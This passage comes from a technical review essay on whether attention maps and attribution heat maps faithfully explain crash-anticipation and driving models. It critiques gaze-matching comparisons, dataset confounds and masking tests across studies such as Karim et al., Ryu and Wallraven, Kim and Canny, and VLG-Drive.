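| Eigen-CAM | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Karim and colleagues concluded that the network focuses on the most salient regions "just like a human does" and that Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM explain its decisions best.

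An NSS of 1.23 is well above chance, but a central blob also scores well above chance on photographs, at 0.92. The comparison doesn't include such a blob, so we can't tell how much of the match arises because both the network and the viewers favour the centre.

All four rows use the same network, so the differences come entirely from the attribution methods. A researcher who used only Grad-CAM would report that the network's attention largely matches where people look, while one who used only Eigen-CAM would report almost no relation.

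The ranking also depends on the measure. Grad-CAM++ has a higher AUC than Grad-CAM, and on ordinary clips it has a higher NSS too. Karim and colleagues prefer Grad-CAM partly because its NSS falls so much on ordinary clips, which they take as a sign that it distinguishes risky scenes from normal ones. They argue that people always look at something, while the network's maps scatter when there is no danger. A poor match with gaze on ordinary clips therefore counts in Grad-CAM's favour, as a close match does on crash clips.

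### Crashes from YouTube, ordinary driving from elsewhere

The drop from 1.23 to 0.50 may be unrelated to danger, because the crash clips and ordinary clips come from different sources. The Car Crash Dataset, introduced in *Uncertainty-based Traffic Accident Anticipation with Spatio-Temporal Relational Learning* (Bao, Yu and Kong, 2020), combines 1,500 crash clips from YouTube with 3,000 ordinary clips from BDD100K, a large collection of driving video. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan think the resulting difference in picture quality is the likely reason many models exceed 99% average precision on this dataset.

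A network that can recognize a YouTube clip by its picture quality can warn on the first frame, and the published warning times suggest that something like this happens. Each clip lasts five seconds, and the crash starts at a random point in the last two. If those points are evenly spread, a network that warned on the first frame of every crash clip would have a mean time-to-accident of about 4 seconds. Karim and colleagues report a longer time, 4.57 seconds. Perhaps they measured each warning time as a share of the time before the crash and multiplied it by five seconds, in which case the network warned, on average, after 9% of that time had passed. A second network from the same group, in *A Dynamic Spatial-temporal Attention Network for Early Anticipation of Traffic Accidents* (2021), averaged 4.87 seconds.

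Tests of one model on two datasets are more informative. On the Car Crash Dataset, Bao, Yu and Kong's model had an average precision of 99.5% and a mean time-to-accident of 4.74 seconds. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan ran it on five-second clips from DADA-2000, again with the crash in the last two seconds, but they took the ordinary clips from uneventful stretches of the same collection of videos. Average precision fell to 63.9% and mean time-to-accident to 1.03 seconds. The DADA-2000 training set was also smaller, so the change in the source of ordinary clips may not explain the whole drop.

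This doesn't prove that Karim and colleagues' network relied on picture quality. Its average precision was 94%, lower than other models reached on the same dataset, so it may not have made full use of the difference in picture quality. But if it did rely on picture quality, its Grad-CAM maps could still overlap with gaze, because compression artefacts tend to gather around detailed objects such as vehicles, which people also look at.

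In one example clip from Karim and colleagues, the crash starts at frame 38, and the risk score reaches the warning threshold at frame 7. They cite the maps at frames 10 and 30 as evidence that the network attended early to two vehicles that the crash would affect. The map at frame 0 was still scattered. The two later maps come after the warning, so they can't show what triggered it.

### Choosing the explanation that looks human

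Karim and colleagues write that their maps highlight pixels that "causally affect" the network's decisions. But their evidence for preferring Grad-CAM is mostly that its maps resemble gaze, which is a test of plausibility.

The score depends on what the network uses and on whether the attribution method reports it correctly, and both are unknown. A high NSS would show that the network uses what people look at if we already knew that Grad-CAM was faithful, and it would be evidence for Grad-CAM if we already knew that the network uses what people look at. Karim and colleagues draw both conclusions from the same score, even though each relies on the other.

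In the junction crash example, the model's risk score depends on the van and hardly at all on the cyclist. If one attribution method highlights the van and another highlights the cyclist, the second will have the higher NSS because most viewers looked at the cyclist. A researcher who selects methods by NSS will keep the second method, discard the correct one, and report that the model relies on the cyclist.

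Choosing a method by how well its maps match human gaze is worse than picking one at random, because it favours maps that hide the model's faults. The more the cues a model uses differ from those a person uses, the further a faithful method will score below an unfaithful one that highlights whatever people find interesting.

Karim and colleagues accept that gaze is an imperfect standard. They think the scores on crash clips understate how good the maps are, because viewers may miss something the network uses. This is reasonable, but it applies to every method in the table. The researchers blame the gaze data for Grad-CAM's mismatches and the method for Eigen-CAM's, and nothing in the scores justifies the different treatment.

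Researchers still judge maps by whether they look right. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan made Grad-CAM maps for VAGNet in 2026 and reported that the model tends to focus on nearby objects, "as expected". They expected this of a sensible model, but a map could show the same focus even if VAGNet is not sensible.

### The same task for people and models

Ryu and Wallraven (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran a more careful comparison. They took 50 crash clips and 50 ordinary ones from DADA-2000 and cut off the last half-second before the collision, or before the end of the clip if there was none. They divided the preceding six seconds into five overlapping two-second windows. Thirty licensed drivers watched all 500 windows in random order and pressed a key after each one to predict whether an accident was about to happen. Their answers and recorded gaze form the Attention-DADA dataset.

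Researchers asked five vision-language models from 2025 the same question about the same windows. None of the models was specially trained to anticipate accidents. Three were open models, whose internals researchers can inspect, and two were commercial models available only as a service. Each model received six differently worded prompts, because small changes in wording can affect the answer.

Ryu and Wallraven scored the answers with macro F1, which calculates F1 separately for "accident" and "no accident" and averages the two. Half the clips contain a crash, so flipping a coin scores about 0.5, and always answering "no accident" scores 0.33. The columns give the time before the event:

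| | 6.5–4.5 s | 5.5–3.5 s | 4.5–2.5 s | 3.5–1.5 s | 2.5–0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| GPT-o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| InternVL-3 (open) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| VideoLLaMA3 (open) | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL (open) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

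People did slightly worse than chance in the earliest window, probably because they mostly answered "no accident" when nothing had gone wrong yet. They improved sharply as the event approached, and the improvement came from the crash clips. The two commercial models started ahead of people but hardly improved. People's lead became statistically significant 3.5 seconds before the event.

Each person saw the same scene in five different windows, so some may have recognized a scene they had already watched almost to its end. But memory should have helped most in the early windows, where people did badly, so it probably had little effect on the results.

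People also increasingly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.13 to 0.77. For the models, Ryu and Wallraven used kappa to measure agreement between a model's answers to the six prompts. It stayed below 0.3 throughout because rewording the question often changed the answer. A heat map for such a model may therefore explain an answer that the model would not have given to a slightly different prompt.

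### Telling the models where to look

If the models did badly because they were looking in the wrong place, showing them the right place should help. Ryu and Wallraven tried two ways of doing this. One added a hint to the prompt, such as "Pay special attention to the vehicle". The other used recorded gaze to alter the video, making the regions where people had looked stand out. (They describe this in one place as strengthening the pixels people looked at and in another as blurring objects at the edges.)

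The prompt hints raised F1 by about 7% for the open models and 6.5% for the commercial ones. Gaze raised it by about 4% for the open models and less than 1% for the commercial ones. In the last window before the event, Gemini scored 0.62 unaided, 0.67 with a hint and 0.60 with gaze.

In the earliest window, when there was often little to see, the hint also raised Gemini's score from 0.54 to 0.59. Perhaps mentioning vehicles made the models more likely to answer "accident", whether or not it changed what they attended to.

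The weak effect of gaze doesn't show that people look at the wrong things. In Pani and Yang's robot study, gaze shaped the model during training, whereas these models received altered pictures that were probably unfamiliar and had no chance to learn what the alteration meant. But the result does suggest that finding the right region wasn't the models' only problem. A person who sees a cyclist still has to judge whether the cyclist and the car will reach the same spot at the same time, and making the cyclist brighter doesn't help with that.

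### Ranking vehicles above the sky

Ryu and Wallraven mapped the models' attention with Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient. This method works only on open models because it requires access to their internals, so the comparison leaves out Gemini and GPT-o4-mini, which made the best unaided predictions.

Input × Gradient produces sparse, speckled maps that are hard to compare pixel by pixel with smooth gaze maps, so Ryu and Wallraven divided each frame into seven categories: people, vehicles, road surfaces, signs and traffic lights, buildings, plants, and sky. They added up the map's brightness within each category, divided by the category's area, and ranked the categories by the result. They did the same for the gaze maps and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau.

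Tau looks at every pair of categories and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. Seven categories make 21 pairs, so

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / 21

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means exactly opposite rankings.

InternVL-3, the most accurate open model, agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The difference was about the same in every window, and neither kind of guidance seemed to change it.

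The categories are too broad to show whether a model focused on the right road user. Suppose that at the junction people look mostly at the cyclist, and their gaze ranks the categories as people, vehicles, road, signs, buildings, plants, sky. A model that focuses on the van might rank vehicles first and people second, with the rest unchanged. Only one pair is in the opposite order, so tau is (20 − 1)/21, or 0.90. A second model focuses on the cyclist but ranks the last four categories in reverse. That puts six pairs in the opposite order, so its tau is (15 − 6)/21, or 0.43, much lower than the score of the model that focuses on the wrong road user.

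The problem can be worse because Ryu and Wallraven count a rider as a person but a bicycle as a vehicle. If people look mainly at the bicycle, a model that attends only to the van can have exactly the same ranking as they do.

The study also does not test whether Input × Gradient is faithful to these models. The method assigns no importance to an input whose value is zero, even if the output depends heavily on it. Depending on how the program scales the pixels, a zero could represent part of a black van or a patch of mid-grey road. A low tau could therefore mean either that InternVL-3 attends to different things from people or that the method measures the model's attention inaccurately.

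Ryu and Wallraven also examined four clips in detail. InternVL-3 matched people well in clips where people's priorities stayed the same, with tau between 0.62 and 0.95, and badly where their priorities kept changing. They conclude that the model can't adjust to people's changing priorities. But they chose the clips for their high or low agreement, so the clips illustrate this conclusion without testing it. In some of the poor matches, people had turned to look at an overpass or an overhead sign. If the model didn't attend to these, it may not have missed anything relevant to a crash.

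The evidence that people reallocate their attention before a crash is also fairly weak. Ryu and Wallraven measured how similar viewers' gaze maps were. In the crash clips, the average correlation between viewers rose from 0.71 in the middle window to 0.74 in the next, with no such change in ordinary clips. The rise is statistically significant, but it shows only that viewers' gaze converged slightly, not what they were looking at.

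### Is a model more accurate when it attends like a person?

If human-like attention helps a model predict crashes, the model should do better on clips where its map matches gaze. Ryu and Wallraven tested this in six conditions: crash clips and ordinary clips, each with no guidance, prompt hints or gaze guidance. In each condition, they compared tau between the clips where the model was more accurate and those where it was less accurate.

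The groups differed significantly only on ordinary clips with prompt hints, where average tau was 0.48 for the clips the model predicted more accurately and 0.36 for the others. No condition with crash clips showed a relationship between tau and accuracy.

With six tests, there is about a 6% chance that at least one falls below the 1% significance level by luck alone, so the one positive result may be real. But it compares 208 clips with 42, and all 250 are overlapping windows from 50 videos. Windows from the same video resemble each other, so the test probably overstates the evidence. The lack of a relationship in crash clips is also hard to interpret, because a measure that can't distinguish the van from the bicycle might miss a real relationship.

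An earlier study, *Seeing What Matters* (Ryu, Ju and Wallraven, 2025), used virtual reality to put 71 drivers through a crash. The drivers approached a fork in the road, knowing that one branch led off a cliff. As they got close, trees suddenly blocked the safe branch, and they had a split second to choose. Another 30 people watched short clips of the approach and predicted which way each driver would go. The researchers gave the same task to vision-language models and image-only models.

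Predictions improved closer to the fork. People predicted better than the models until the last period, when the models did better. Meanwhile, agreement between the models' attention and people's fell to a level that was low or close to zero. Ryu, Ju and Wallraven conclude that accurate models can rely on different visual strategies from people.

The task may partly explain this. The observers were predicting only which way a driver would turn, not whether there would be a crash. Shortly before the fork, the car has usually begun to turn, and the whole view shifts sideways. A model could detect that shift from almost any part of the image, while people looked at the trees or the cliff. The study also covers only one staged scene, and its conclusion about strategies assumes that the models' attention maps are faithful. Still, like the results for DRIVE and BADAS-2.0, it doesn't support the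 idea that models with more human-like maps give better warnings.

In object detection, by contrast, *Humans vs. AI in Detecting Vehicles and Humans in Driving Scenarios* reports that YOLOv5s, a small detector, did better when it attended to features more like those people attended to. The detector matched human experts at finding vehicles but did much worse at finding people, where its attention was also less human-like.

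The two results needn't conflict. Someone asked to find a pedestrian has to look at the pedestrian, and a detector needs evidence from the same place. The evidence for a coming crash may be spread across a closing gap, a wet road and a car's speed, so two good predictors could use different parts of it. Matching human attention is therefore probably a better sign of a good model in detection than in crash anticipation.

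### Asking a model where people would look

In other studies, a vision-language model predicts where people look. The results mostly test what the model has learned about people, though they can be mistaken for evidence about the model's own attention.

Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, showed ten students 33 still images of streets, corridors and other places for ten seconds each. They asked GPT-4o for 20 to 25 points where people would look and blurred the points into a map. The map had an average NSS of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.52 with the students' gaze. Gemini Pro did somewhat better, with an NSS of 1.13 and a correlation of 0.57.

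The prompt supplied much of the answer by instructing the model to act as an expert on visual saliency, give high weights to faces, people, vehicles, hazards, animals and readable text, and favour the centre slightly. A model that could find those things in a picture would do fairly well with no other information about gaze. An NSS of 0.99 is also not far above the score of a central blob on photographs.

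Wang and Vallejo conclude that GPT-4o can identify regions of potential risk. But the students weren't looking for risks. The researchers had told them they would later pick the pictures they liked most and least. The prompt also asked GPT-4o where people would look, so its answers don't show which parts of the picture it would use to judge whether a scene was dangerous.

In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) ran a stricter test with 4,887 photographs, none chosen for driving. One group of people had searched each picture for an object such as a bottle, and another group had studied it for a memory test. Zhang gave two models the same two tasks and asked where they would look. When the object was present, the Qwen model's search points had a correlation of 0.73 with the gaze of people who were searching and 0.15 with the gaze of those who were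 memorizing. When the object was absent, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.19. A model that always picked the center of the picture couldn't produce this pattern, because its points would be the same for both tasks.

Zhang also made maps from the models' attention weights, and these matched gaze less well than the points the models named. Using 54 pilot pictures, Zhang chose the layers whose weights best matched people's gaze during search, and kept those layers for the main experiment. For the memory task, no broad band of layers matched, so Zhang used a single layer from each model.

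Because it uses new pictures, this is a fair test of whether some layers resemble human gaze. It doesn't show that those layers matter most to the model's answer, for the same reason that a high NSS doesn't show that Grad-CAM is faithful. Zhang cautions that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism.

In the study, when the object was absent, the Qwen model often concluded that it wasn't there before listing the places where it might have been. The list resembled a person's search, but the model didn't use it to reach its conclusion.

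Even a nearly perfect match with human gaze can be weak evidence that a model attends to the same things as people. *Towards Physics-informed Spatial Intelligence with Human Priors* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2025) includes a driving benchmark that gave models the gaze maps from five earlier frames and asked for the next one. The two best models, InternVL2.5-26B and Qwen-VL-2.5-7B, reached correlations of 0.95, but the researchers found from the outputs that both had simply averaged the five maps. Each recorded map pools gaze over six consecutive frames, so neighbouring maps probably share much of their data, and averaging is hard to beat. Other models blurred the average or looked for edges in it, and did worse.

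A model can average five maps without seeing the road. The smaller of the two models that best predicted gaze was also among the weakest at placing vehicles and signs on a grid of the scene, so its gaze predictions are little evidence of how well it understood the traffic.

### What a match or a mismatch can show

How much we can learn from a match depends on whether the attribution method would have given a different map for a different model. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that the anticipation model depends on the cyclist and that it doesn't. One method highlights the cyclist 90% of the time if the model depends on them and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If this method highlights the cyclist, the probability that the model depends on them rises from 50% to 90%. Another method highlights conspicuous objects, and it highlights the cyclist 70% of the time whether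 or not the model depends on them. If this second method highlights the cyclist, the probability stays at 50%.

NSS would be high in both cases, and more viewers or a better eye tracker wouldn't help distinguish them. The researcher needs to know how the attribution method behaves on models already shown by other means to depend on an object. Choosing the method on that basis, before comparing it with gaze, avoids the circularity in Karim and colleagues' study.

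The match between a model's map and human gaze should also be compared with an upper and a lower limit. Agreement between viewers, which Ryu and Wallraven report, gives a rough upper limit. For a lower limit, a researcher could score the model's map against gaze from a different clip. If the score hardly drops, the match comes from habits that apply to every clip, such as looking at the road ahead. Zhang's comparison between tasks is a similar check for photographs.

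A mismatch between people's gaze and a model's attention map can have several causes. The model may depend on something irrelevant, such as picture quality, or on something useful that people took in without looking at it, such as lane markings. The viewers may have missed the hazard, or the map may not show what the model uses. These causes call for different responses, from retraining the model to leaving it alone, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which is needed.

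Mismatches between the model's map and human gaze are still useful for deciding what to examine. An engineer with thousands of clips and little time could start with those where the model gave a high risk score but its map was dark on the object nearly everyone watched. In the junction crash, this would lead the engineer to the van, and erasing the van would show that the score depended on it. If the engineer had used a method chosen because its maps resemble gaze, the map would probably have been bright on the cyclist, and the engineer would not have selected the clip.

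## Does the output change when the highlighted regions are masked?

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested their steering model's attention map by hiding the highlighted regions of the input one at a time and running the model again. They kept a region in the map only if hiding it affected the steering. This masking test, a type of intervention test, requires no gaze data and no opinion about what a good model ought to use.

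If a heat map is faithful, hiding a bright region should change the output more than hiding a dark region of the same size. This is hard to test because a network has no input that means "nothing here", so it also responds to whatever covers the region.

### Covering the bright patches one at a time

Kim and Canny's model predicts how sharply the car should turn. It shrinks each frame to 160 by 80 pixels and converts it into a grid of 20 by 10 cells. A recurrent layer gives every cell an attention weight, and the model multiplies the cell's features by that weight before calculating the steering. Kim and Canny then filter the map as follows:

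1. They enlarge the grid of weights to the size of the frame and blur it.
2. They scatter 500 points over the map at random, with more points landing where it is brighter. Time is a third dimension, so a group of points can extend over several frames.
3. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN joins points that lie close together and discards isolated ones.
4. They draw a convex outline around each cluster in each frame.
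5. They set all the pixels inside one outline to zero, which turns them black, and run the model again. They repeat this for each cluster.
6. They delete the clusters that made no difference.

On the Comma.ai dataset, about seven hours of highway and city driving, 62% of the attention clusters had no real effect on the steering when masked. On an hour of highway driving from a Hyundai research centre, the figure was 58%. A viewer who took the bright patches as reasons for the steering would therefore have been wrong about more than half of them. The model's steering errors were about the same as those of similar networks without attention, so it wasn't an unusually bad model.

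Kim and Canny's explanation is that attention has to let through every region that might matter, and later layers then determine which ones affect the output. For example, their network attends to trees and bushes in parts of the image where road signs often appear. If they are right, a bright patch marks a region that might matter but may not affect the output.

The exact percentages depend on how large a change counts as an effect, which Kim and Canny don't specify. They also describe the effect as a drop in prediction performance, meaning that the steering moves further from what the human driver did. Hiding a region that pulled the steering the wrong way would improve performance. The filter might therefore delete that region, even though the output depended on it and an engineer looking for faults would want to see it.

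Masking one cluster at a time can also miss regions the model uses interchangeably. Suppose a model can steer by either the left or the right lane marking. Hiding either one alone changes nothing because the other is still visible. The filter therefore deletes both, even though the model needs one of them to steer, so 62% may be too high.

In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) found a similar problem with a planner at the self-driving company Waymo. Ordinary attention highlighted everything that could be salient, and the planner became less accurate. They then compressed the attended features into a single short vector, a bottleneck with room for only the most useful information. The maps became much sparser, often covering just a few vehicles, and accuracy improved slightly. However, the road layout reached the planner through a separate branch that the maps don't cover. A sparse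 map is also easier to read, but it could still highlight the wrong vehicle.

Not every recent study runs a masking test. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) scores a driving model's maps by how well they overlap with reference regions and how closely their brightness correlates with the controls. That correlation could arise even if the highlighted regions don't affect the controls, for example if braking and map brightness both increase at junctions.

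### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known dispute about attention weights concerns models that classify text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. They concluded that standard attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations.

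Different attention weights can give the same result. Suppose a model's risk score is a weighted average of 0.9 for the van, 0.7 for the cyclist and 0.8 for a parked car. Splitting the weight equally between the van and the cyclist gives 0.80, and so does putting all of it on the parked car. The two heat maps would highlight entirely different objects, so it's hard to see how either could be the reason for the score.

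Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had taken the attention weights from a trained model and altered them separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. In the example above, a network that learned to assess the van and the cyclist might never put all its weight on the parked car. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers an explanation, which needn't be the only possible one.

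In one of several tests proposed in "Attention is not not Explanation", each model was retrained with equal weights on every word. This barely lowered F1 (the combined measure of precision and recall) on a set of news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If a model does just as well without learned weights, the paper argues, there is little point in using those weights to explain it. Retraining also avoids a problem with the flattened attention map in DRIVE, which was given to a finished model that had never received a flat map.

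In another test, they took the weights from a trained attention model and fixed them inside a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this network too. For comparison, they trained an adversary, a model that makes nearly the same predictions as the original but with weights as different as possible. The table gives the simpler network's F1 on two sets of hospital records and two sets of film reviews:

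| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four datasets, the original weights were more useful than the adversary's, so they weren't arbitrary. On the fourth, the anaemia records, the adversary's weights worked just as well.

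This is a good reply to the argument about alternative weights, but it doesn't answer the other half of Jain and Wallace's case, which is that attention correlates weakly with other measures of importance, including what happens when a word is left out. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that finding and call the experiments convincing. Leaving out a word is a masking test, so the two sides largely agree on the question that matters most for a heat map. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes similar results from Serrano and Smith in 2019. Removing highly attended words often had little effect, while removing words with little attention sometimes caused the model to fail badly.

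### Maps that barely depend on the model

A more basic worry is that attribution maps might look much the same whatever the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrawing the map at each stage. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change a great deal.

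The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed, while the maps from plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM did change. A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed this test too, and the two guided methods failed again.

Ryu and Wallraven used Input × Gradient on vision-language models. When the network's layers were randomized, the signs of this method's values became unrelated to the originals almost immediately, but the outline of a bird stayed visible even after many layers had random weights. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradient by the input image. Someone judging the map by eye could easily miss that most of the network was now random.

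Adebayo and colleagues point out that some of these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. On a dashcam frame, an edge detector would outline cars, cyclists and road signs. People look at those too, so its output might match their gaze fairly well while containing no information about any driving model.

Grad-CAM passed a test of whether its maps depend on the network's weights. This is a better reason for Karim and colleagues to use it than the maps' resemblance to gaze, but it doesn't show that the brightest region matters most to the output.

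*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that failing the test isn't conclusive either, because the result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a map may highlight it whether the network is trained or random. Guided Backprop passed when the pictures combined several objects and only one of them determined the label. Dashcam frames usually contain many objects, so the test should be fairly informative for them.

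### Bright patches in vision-language models

Many recent driving planners build on vision-language models, which divide an image into patches and store each patch as a vector called a visual token. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that such models consistently give high attention weights to some irrelevant patches. They call these patches visual attention sinks. In the attention maps for one picture, the same patches were bright for both "knife" and "cup". The sinks' tokens have extremely large values in a few dimensions, as does the start-of-text token in language models. Masking the sinks had no significant effect on the models' performance.

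A bright patch on a driving model's attention map could be a sink too. The driving policy in *Discrete-WAM* (2026) attends to lanes, vehicles and signs, but also steadily to the sky. Masking the upper part of the image made the planned paths slightly worse. Given only the upper part, the policy still produced plausible paths, though they were the least accurate. *Discrete-WAM* suggests that these patches provide general context about the scene, so they may not be pure sinks, but they still don't mark objects the car is steering around.

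Models can also store information about an object in patches that don't show it. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to use the order of coloured squares in a picture. Replacing the squares' tokens with tokens from a picture with the opposite order didn't reliably change the answer. When the researchers also replaced the tokens for the strips of background around the squares, the answer switched.

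*Where To Look?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in the vision model CLIP. Across 100 examples, the correlation between a token's effect on the output and its overlap with the object in question was only 0.062. Some tokens with a strong effect didn't overlap with the object at all. So blanking the cyclist's tokens inside the network might leave information about the cyclist in the tokens for the road. Covering the cyclist's pixels before the network processes the frame avoids this problem but puts an unnatural patch in the picture.

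Researchers can also test attention by increasing it. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen, 2026) added up to 4 to the match scores of the patches showing a vehicle ahead, just before the softmax. In the planner Alpamayo-R1, adding 4 multiplies those patches' weights by about 55 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, so a vehicle with 5% of the attention would end up with about 74%.

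In 50 simulated lane changes, the strongest setting moved the planned path by about 17 cm on average when applied to the last eight layers. Alpamayo-R1 starts its path from random noise, and in three test scenes, changing only the random seed moved the path by 3.23 metres on average. The much smaller effect of attention was detectable because both runs used the same seed.

This shows that attention affects the path, but not that the vehicle itself affects it. Raising attention on a patch of empty road might have moved the path just as far. Prasad and colleagues call this comparison the most important missing experiment.

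Camera images may not be the main input. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) concludes that driving vision-language models rely heavily on text supplied with the images when they plan. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a test on one scene in which the planner AlpaMayo-1.5 received five written rationales, each calling for a different path, and planned the same path every time. The paper concludes that the planner uses the camera images and the car's recent motion but not the rationale. A heat map over the frame shows only how the planner divides its attention within the image, so it leaves out the car's motion.

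### VLG-Drive passes a masking test

As *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) argues, a large attention weight lets more of a region's signal through, so removing that region should tend to have a larger effect on the output. Attention weights should therefore be most informative in models where they control most of what reaches the output.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VLG-Drive*, tested a planner of this kind. It divides the images from three front cameras into 1,530 cells, each with features from a vision-language model and a model of 3D geometry. A small decoder with three layers attends to these cells and predicts eight waypoints covering the next four seconds. The researchers replaced the features of selected cells with the average for the same camera and measured how far the waypoints moved:

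| Cells replaced | Average movement of the waypoints |
|---|---|
| The 5% with the most attention | 0.717 m |
| A random 5% | 0.066 m |
| The 5% with the least attention | 0.0009 m |
| Cells along the path ahead | 0.414 m |
| The same number of random cells | 0.043 m |

Replacing the most attended cells had about eleven times the effect of replacing equally large random groups, a comparison that Kim and Canny's test lacked. This is strong evidence that the planner's attention weights are a faithful guide to at least which groups of cells matter.

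Part of the result follows from the design. The decoder multiplies each cell's features by its attention weight, so a cell with almost no weight can hardly affect the path, whatever its features are. That probably accounts for most of the 0.0009 m. But the design did not guarantee that the most attended cells would affect the path so much, because they could have been attention sinks, which receive high weight but contribute little to the output.

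The result is compatible with Kim and Canny's 62%. The top 5% is about 77 cells, which were all replaced at once. If only 20 of them affected the path, it would move just as far, and the other 57 would be highlighted despite having no effect. Replacing smaller groups would show how many cells matter.

The planner's attention was concentrated along the path the car was about to take, which covered 2.19% of the grid cells but received 12.89% of the attention. Attention also shifted with the route command. When the command was to turn left, the front-left camera received 36.9% of the attention and the front-right camera 23.6%. When it was to turn right, they received 15.1% and 32.8%. Drivers' gaze similarly depends on where they are going.

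These results apply to whole regions rather than individual objects. If a van is on the path ahead, the same cells contain the van and the road around it, so replacing them doesn't show which one the planner used. Each cell's features may also include information from elsewhere in the image, because the vision-language model has already combined the patches. To learn whether the planner responds to the van, researchers would have to remove the van and leave the road.

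The test covers twelve scenes, one for each combination of four route commands and three levels of planning error. Twelve scenes are enough to show a tenfold difference in averages, but too few to estimate how often a single scene's map would mislead someone. Zhang and colleagues also didn't choose the scenes for how dangerous they were, so the result may not hold in the seconds before a crash.

### What should replace the masked region?

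Suppose a researcher covers the cyclist at a junction with a black rectangle, and the model's risk score falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The score may have fallen because the model was using the cyclist, or because the rectangle is unlike anything in its training data. If the same rectangle over empty road lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.62, most of the original drop came from adding the rectangle rather than hiding the cyclist.

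*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) points out that unnatural masked images change a model's predictions even when the masked pixels are chosen at random. The paper therefore uses random masking as a baseline and measures how much each attribution method improves on it. A masking test is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

The choice of fill can also determine which attribution method appears most faithful. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, using the deletion test. This test covers pixels one after another, starting with those the method rates most important, and the method scores well if the model's output falls quickly. Changing the fill, for example from black to noise or the average colour, changed the ranking of the methods.

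They prove that this can happen even in a linear model, where each input's effect is easy to see. Suppose a model adds 3 times input A to 1 times input B, and A is 0.1 while B is 0.8. Replacing each with zero lowers the output by 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B, so B seems more important. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by an average of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so A seems more important. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different effects, so a researcher who reports only one has chosen which method scores better.

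The fill used to mask a region should remove the region's information while keeping the image natural. Picard and colleagues found that the usual fills don't do both. A light blur looks fairly natural but may leave a van recognizable, while a black patch hides the van but looks unlike anything on a road. The classifier also confidently predicted a class for some images made entirely of fill.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the masked region with a plausible background. The 2025 perturbation metric uses inpainting, which separates attribution methods from random masking more clearly than other fills do, but Picard and colleagues found that it doesn't remove the trade-off. A generator given a van-shaped gap in a queue of traffic might well paint another van.

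*DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that process documents, picks the fill for masked regions that changes the model's output least overall. Its reasoning is that all fills remove information, so any extra change probably comes from unnatural input. I find this rule risky for driving, because a fill that leaves the van half visible would also change the output little.

Other researchers replace features inside the network instead of pixels. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) replaces them with the average of all the image's visual tokens and argues that this keeps the network's internal values within their normal range. VLG-Drive uses a similar fill. Averaging avoids drawing a black shape on the road, but the average of sky, tarmac and van may not resemble any real patch.

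A more thorough solution is to train the model on video with missing regions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and the model has trained on inputs altered in the same way. A crash-anticipation model trained with random patches missing would be less likely to mistake a masked region for a hazard. But it would be a different model, perhaps with more cues to fall back on, so testing it wouldn't explain the model already in the car.

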